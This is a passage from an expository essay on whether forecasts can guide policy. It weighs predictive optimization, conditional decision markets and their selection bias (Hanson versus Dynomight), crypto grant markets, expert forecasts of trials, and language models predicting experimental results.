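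Matthew Johnson, David Levine and Michael Toffel (2023) measured the effects of workplace inspections by using the American safety regulator's random selection of some workplaces. They estimated that the regulator could have prevented up to twice as many injuries by inspecting the workplaces where inspections do the most good. Inspecting those with the highest forecast number of injuries would have prevented nearly as many, so forecast risk was a good guide to benefit here. These gains come from a simulation, but the simulation is based on measured effects.

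### The case against predictive optimization

Angelina Wang, Sayash Kapoor, Solon Barocas and Arvind Narayanan reach nearly the opposite conclusion in their 2023 paper on predictive optimization, the use of forecasts to make decisions about individuals. They argue that these systems fail by their developers' own standards of accuracy, fairness and efficiency. They reviewed 387 reports, articles and web pages and chose eight important uses to study closely, including bail and school dropout.

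Besides the gap between good predictions and good decisions, they object that the recorded outcome is often a poor stand-in for what an agency cares about, that social outcomes are hard to predict, that accuracy differs between groups, that people game the scores, and that models are used in conditions unlike those in their training data. A sepsis warning system that many American hospitals use is an example of the last problem. In a test by outside researchers, which Liu and colleagues cite, it missed 67% of patients with sepsis while raising alerts for 18% of all hospitalized patients.

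Their point about appeals has received less attention. A person who wants to challenge a decision needs to know the reasons for it and to have someone listen. But a forecast about something that has not happened yet is hard to dispute, and an agency that gave everyone a proper hearing would lose much of the time the algorithm was supposed to save.

Wang and colleagues find that these problems affect all eight uses, and that redesigning the systems does not easily remove them. They think developers should have to show that a system is not harmful before anyone uses it.

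Ludwig and colleagues can reply that judges also make forecasts, often badly, and that many of the same objections apply to them, since a judge's hunch is hard to appeal against too. Ludwig and colleagues also think algorithms have an advantage at scale, because software works as well for the millionth case as for the first. Wang and colleagues would see that scale as a danger, since a mistake in one system affects everybody it scores.

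I think Wang and colleagues are right that accuracy is poor evidence of benefit. In Wisconsin and Virginia, forecasts influenced or guided decisions for years without clearly improving results. But the college placement trial shows that such systems can work, and it worked in the way Ludwig and colleagues would expect.

The two camps also agree more about what to do next than their conclusions suggest. Ludwig and colleagues want more research on the algorithms they studied, including careful evaluation, and do not recommend rolling them out. A developer could use such evaluation to meet the burden of proof that Wang and colleagues demand. But a trial cannot settle whether a court may jail someone because of what people with similar records have done. A student whom the algorithm places in the wrong course may lose a term, but a defendant who would have come to court may lose months in jail,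 and a lower average rate of missed court dates does not justify that harm to the defendant.

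## Can the effect of a policy itself be forecast?

Governments often have to decide on a policy before trial results arrive. A forecast of the policy's effects could guide that decision. Researchers have tried to get such forecasts from betting markets, experts and, most recently, language models.

### Betting on what a policy would do

In an ordinary prediction market, traders buy contracts that pay 1 dollar if some event happens, so the price shows roughly how likely they think the event is. The economist Robin Hanson proposed a variation in 1996, as he recalls in *My Best Idea* (2026). A company that may replace its chief executive opens two markets on its own future value. Trades in one market count only if the board replaces the chief, and trades in the other count only if it keeps the chief. Otherwise, traders get their money back. Each price is a conditional forecast, meaning a forecast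 of the company's value given one of the two decisions, and the board picks the option with the higher price.

*Shall we vote on values, but bet on beliefs?* (Hanson, 2013) applies the idea to government. It proposes a system called futarchy, in which voters would choose a measure of national welfare and the government would adopt the policies that traders expect to raise it.

The main objection is that the price shows what tends to accompany a decision, which can differ from what the decision causes. Suppose a firm is equally likely to be weak, and worth 50, or strong, and worth 100. The board knows which, but traders don't. Replacing the chief would add 5 in either case. Boards replace the chief in 90% of weak firms and 10% of strong ones, so 90% of the firms that replace their chief are weak and 90% of those that don't are strong. The prices settle at:

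E[value | replaced] = 0.9 × 55 + 0.1 × 105 = 60

E[value | kept] = 0.1 × 50 + 0.9 × 100 = 95

A new chief seems to cost the firm 35. But the board needs a different pair of numbers:

E[value | do(replace)] = 0.5 × 55 + 0.5 × 105 = 80

E[value | do(keep)] = 0.5 × 50 + 0.5 × 100 = 75

The first two figures are accurate forecasts, so traders have no reason to correct them. A trader who knows that a new chief adds 5 would still lose money by paying 80 for the first contract, because that bet mostly counts when the firm is weak. Treating these forecasts as the effect of replacing the chief would repeat the mistake that the official who abolished tutoring made with school records.

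Hanson described the problem as early as 2002 in his slides *Conditional Markets*, where he calls it decision selection bias and uses a very similar example of a chief executive. He says it arises when traders expect the decision makers to use information that the traders lack, and he thinks it is uncommon.

### Hanson's remedies

One remedy is to let board members trade, or others with the same information. Their trades would reveal whether the firm is weak. The prices would then settle at 55 with a new chief and 50 with the current one if the firm is weak, or 105 and 100 if it is strong. Either way, the price would be 5 higher with a new chief. If the board knew no more than the traders, the prices would be 80 and 75. Hanson also wants boards to announce when they will decide and to use the prices from just before the decision, so that no news arrives in between.

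Another remedy is to make some decisions at random. In *Decision Selection Bias*, Hanson imagines that the decision-maker rolls two dice and, if both show one, tosses a coin to choose. If bets count only when the coin decides, the firm's condition does not affect which option is chosen, and the prices are again 80 and 75.

The coin would pick the worse option in only 1 decision in 72. But traders would get their money back 35 times out of 36, so they would have little reason to study the firm, and a chief who wanted to stay could bid up the "kept" price at little risk.

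Hanson's less harmful version is to randomly reject 5% of the changes that the market would otherwise have approved, since cancelling a good change usually does less damage than adopting a bad one. In the example, if 5% of the boards' replacements fell through at random, the "kept" price would fall only from 95 to 93, because most firms that keep their chief do so by choice. A reader's comment on the post suggests fixing this with a market whose trades count only when the rejection was random. The firms with randomly rejected replacements are 90% weak, so their "kept" price would be 55, against 60 for replacement, and the gap of 5 is the true effect.

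*Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) seeks to avoid random decisions, which sometimes require the decision-maker to choose an option that forecasters expect to be worse. It proposes paying forecasters to predict an observable proxy for the consequences of each option. This requires knowing how the proxy relates to the outcome, which is another causal question.

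### The 2025 argument over two coins

In June 2025 the pseudonymous blogger Dynomight, in *Futarchy's fundamental flaw*, argued that the problem is general. *Prediction Markets are Confounded* made much the same argument in 2015. One of Dynomight's examples is a market on the risk of nuclear war if an American president orders a no-fly zone over Ukraine. Traders would consider the danger of the no-fly zone itself, but they would also see the order as a sign that the president was willing to take other risks.

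Dynomight also argued that putting the market in charge does not solve the problem. Suppose that coin A lands heads 60% of the time, while coin B always lands the same way, with a 59% chance that it is heads. After a week of trading, the organiser flips whichever coin has the higher price, pays $1 per contract if it lands heads, and refunds the bets on the other coin. A is the better coin, but a trader should pay more for B. If B always lands heads, other traders will find out and bid it up, and the contract will pay. If it always lands tails, its price will collapse and the trader will get a refund.

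Bolton Bailey ran a version of this on Manifold, a site where people bet with play money. Under the rules, the truth about coin B would be revealed a day before the close. According to *Manifold becomes a battleground for a long-standing debate*, the price of B soon rose to about 90%.

In *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, Hanson agreed that the price was badly biased. He attributed the bias to new information that comes out after traders set a price but before somebody decides. By the time the Manifold market closed, everybody knew what coin B was and the prices were right. Waiting to decide was also sensible, because flipping B if it is the heads coin and A otherwise gives an 84% chance of heads, far better than choosing either coin at the start.

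Dynomight's second version is harder to dismiss. Each day there is a 1 in 30 chance that the market closes at once, and a 1 in 30 chance that the organiser reveals coin B. The decision is then as likely to come before the news as after it. If q is the chance that B is the heads coin, a fair price for B before the news is

q ÷ (0.5 + 0.5q)

If q is 59%, the price is 74 cents, so a sudden close would select B, which is only one percentage point less likely to land heads than the other coin. But if q is 45%, the price is still 62 cents, and the market would select a coin with a 45% chance of heads over one with a 60% chance.

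Hanson's answer is to hold a separate market just before each possible decision date, with "wait" as a third option. This works if the decision-maker learns nothing between the last trade and the decision. A company could probably arrange that, but a president deciding on a no-fly zone will nearly always have secret information and can hardly let the other people who know it trade.

Dynomight also proved that no payout formula can remove the bias if traders always get refunds when the price is too low. Two traders may agree on how likely a policy is to go ahead and on what will follow if it does, but disagree about what it would do in the cases where the price is too low for it to go ahead. Because bets are refunded in those cases, both traders expect the same payout from any bet, and their disagreement cannot affect the price. The proof does not apply if the policy is sometimes adopted at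 random even when the price is too low, because some bets at low prices then pay out.

Hanson and Dynomight disagree less than the titles of their pieces suggest. Hanson argues that anyone who recommends policies based on regressions should also accept recommendations based on markets. Dynomight wants more conditional markets too, but would view their prices with the same skepticism as other observational statistics, as one piece of evidence. Treated this way, a market collects what people already believe, and it needs an identifying assumption as much as a regression does.

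### Grants chosen by market

The first uses with real stakes came from cryptocurrency organisations. In spring 2025 Optimism, which runs a group of linked blockchain networks, let 430 forecasters choose five of 22 projects to receive grants meant to attract deposits to the networks. Its usual council separately picked five from the same list. Optimism's *Futarchy v1 Preliminary Findings* reports that deposits in the forecasters' five projects grew by about $32.5 million more than in the council's. Most of this difference came from one project, which the council had ranked sixth.

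The forecasts were poor. Traders expected the five winners to attract about $239 million, roughly $200 million too much. They expected their favourite to attract $59 million, but it attracted nothing. They were betting play money, so they had little to lose by exaggerating.

Even accurate forecasts would not have shown the grants' effect on deposits, because Optimism asked how much each project's deposits would grow with a grant but not how much they would grow without one. A project that was already growing fast would rank high even if the grant did nothing for it, much as a risk score can select pupils whom tutoring will not help. Optimism's follow-up, *S7 Grants Council Impact Analysis*, at first found that the grants seemed to raise deposits, but the apparent effect was no longer statistically significant after adjusting for each project's earlier growth. With only five funded projects,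 the analysis could not have detected a modest effect.

In July 2025 the Uniswap Foundation, which supports another cryptocurrency network, asked both questions. Geer (2025), in *Case Study*, describes how 29 forecasters traded on what deposits at four lending services would be with and without a $100,000 grant. The service with the biggest gap between the two forecasts won the grant. Its deposits averaged $207 million over 30 days, 11.8% above the forecast. The forecast with the grant was therefore fairly good, but the forecast without it remains untested, and so does the estimated effect. Geer also reports that insiders had more influence than the foundation expected. Hanson wants insiders to trade because of what they know, but insiders at a lending service also want their service to win the grant.

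*Where are all the decision markets* gives a practical reason why these markets are still rare. Millions of people have a view on a presidential election, but very few know enough to judge which of two strategies would be better for a particular company, and most of the information they would need is private.

### Experts who guess the results of trials

Researchers can avoid selection bias by forecasting the result of a randomised trial, because a good forecast of that result is a forecast of the policy's effect.

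In 2018 the economists Stefano DellaVigna and Devin Pope published a test of how well academics can forecast such effects. Nearly 10,000 online workers pressed two keys in turn for ten minutes, each under one of 18 schemes that offered different payments or other encouragement. The researchers told 208 academics the results of three schemes and asked them to forecast the other fifteen. The average forecast had a correlation of 0.77 with the results and was more accurate than 96% of the individual forecasts. Professors with more citations or higher rank did no better than others.

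Experts did much worse at forecasting the results of a 2021 trial that Katherine Milkman led at an American gym chain. Thirty scientists designed 54 four-week programmes to get people to exercise, and the researchers tested them on about 61,000 members. About 45% of the programmes significantly raised weekly visits, by between 9% and 27%. Outside judges, including professors of public health and professionals in behavioural science, could not predict which programmes would work best and greatly overestimated the benefits.

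Differences between the two tasks probably explain much of this. Paying people more to press keys has a large and familiar effect, and the academics had three results to start from. The gym programmes were mostly variations on reminders and small rewards and had similar effects, so some of the variation the judges were trying to predict was due to chance. A government choosing among similar programmes faces the same difficulty.

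### Language models that forecast trials

Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues tested whether GPT-4 could predict the results of 70 survey experiments on representative samples of Americans (*Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, 2024). In such an experiment, researchers show people different messages, chosen at random, and compare their answers. Hewitt and colleagues described the messages to GPT-4, had it simulate the answers of many different Americans, and compared the simulated groups. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.85 with 476 measured effects and were at least as accurate as those of human forecasters. The correlation was 0.90 for studies that were unpublished when GPT-4's training ended, whose results it could not have read. The version published in 2026, *Large language models can predict results social science experiments*, covers 469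 effects and 119,330 participants.

Reading a message and answering a question is close to what a language model does all the time, unlike going to the gym or staying in school. Chen, Hu and Lu (2025), in *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models*, tested models on 276 field experiments from leading economics research and reported 78% accuracy. The models were much weaker on experiments about ethnicity, social norms and ethical dilemmas. These experiments came from the published literature, so the models may have gotten some of the answers right by recalling the results.

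*Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* (Vivalt, 2026) is the strongest test so far. Vivalt gave AI models without web access the plans that economists had registered before their trials and asked them to predict the size of each effect. She scored the predictions only against results that came out after the models' training data ended. She dropped about half of the questions because the published result didn't match the plan closely enough.

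OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra answered 862 questions from 21 papers. The errors below are average squared errors, measured in standard deviations of each outcome. The last column subtracts the part due to chance in the trials and covers only the 538 questions for which Vivalt could calculate that part.

| Forecast | Squared error | Without chance in the trials |
|---|---|---|
| No effect in any trial | 0.040 | 0.038 |
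| The average effect in the other papers | 0.035 | 0.032 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.030 | 0.025 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.021 | 0.015 |

Half of Astra's forecasts were within 0.053 standard deviations of the result. For comparison, Tennessee's small classes raised scores by about 0.2 standard deviations. The newer models' forecasts were only slightly too spread out, since a forecast larger by 0.10 went with a real effect larger by about 0.09. The models also gave 80% ranges, and about 80% of these contained the result. Forecasts with wider ranges tended to be less accurate, so the width of a range gave some indication of how reliable the forecast was.

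These errors are small on average but can still lead to a wrong choice. The last figure for Astra, 0.0145 before rounding, corresponds to a typical error of about 0.12. Suppose one programme raises scores by 0.2 and another by 0.1. If the errors in the two forecasts are independent and follow a bell curve, the worse programme will have the higher forecast more than a quarter of the time. A few badly forecast papers account for much of the error, so the chance of a wrong ranking is probably lower for most pairs.

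### Has anyone skipped the causal study?

Vivalt's models forecast the effects of new programmes without a new trial and apparently without an explicit causal model, which is more than many economists would have expected. The forecasts still depend on causal studies.

The models learned from vast amounts of text, including reports of earlier experiments. A crude forecast assumes that a new effect will equal the average of the old ones, and the table shows that this already beats assuming no effect. Astra cut the error by a further 39%, presumably because it could judge which past findings resemble the new case and combine them with what it had learned about people in general. Vivalt's test can't separate these two sources of skill, but neither replaces causal knowledge. Trials were also needed to check Astra's forecasts, since without the new results in 21 papers nobody would know whether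 to trust them.

A model based only on past trials should do worst on policies unlike any that were tested. Vivalt's sample provides little evidence about such policies, because nearly all of it consists of programmes that can be assigned by lottery, unlike a change in interest rates. Very few of the trials found harm, so her results are also weak evidence about whether a model would identify a damaging policy in advance.

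A perfect forecast of a trial can also be a poor forecast of the policy. In most published experiments people choose whether to take part, and in *Two Selection Problems, One Bias Term*, List (2026) argues that this biases the results just as letting people choose their own treatment would. Suppose a third of pupils would sign up for a trial of extra lessons and gain 0.3 standard deviations, while the rest would gain 0.1. The trial will measure a gain of 0.3, and a good model will forecast 0.3. If the ministry makes the lessons compulsory, the average gain across all pupils will be about 0.17.

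*Using large language models as a source of human behavioral data* finds that replacing human subjects with simulated ones is unreliable, though it sometimes gives a fair approximation. The paper concentrates on ways to use model predictions without replacing human subjects.

Vivalt sets a lower standard, which seems right for most decisions. Officials often have no trial to consult, so a model's forecast only needs to be better than their own guess. She also asks what research gains from trials whose results a model can already predict. One response is to run fewer of those trials and more where the models' forecast ranges are wide or the policy is new. If governments stopped running trials because the forecasts seemed good enough, there would be few recent results for fitting later models, and nobody would notice when the forecasts began to fail.
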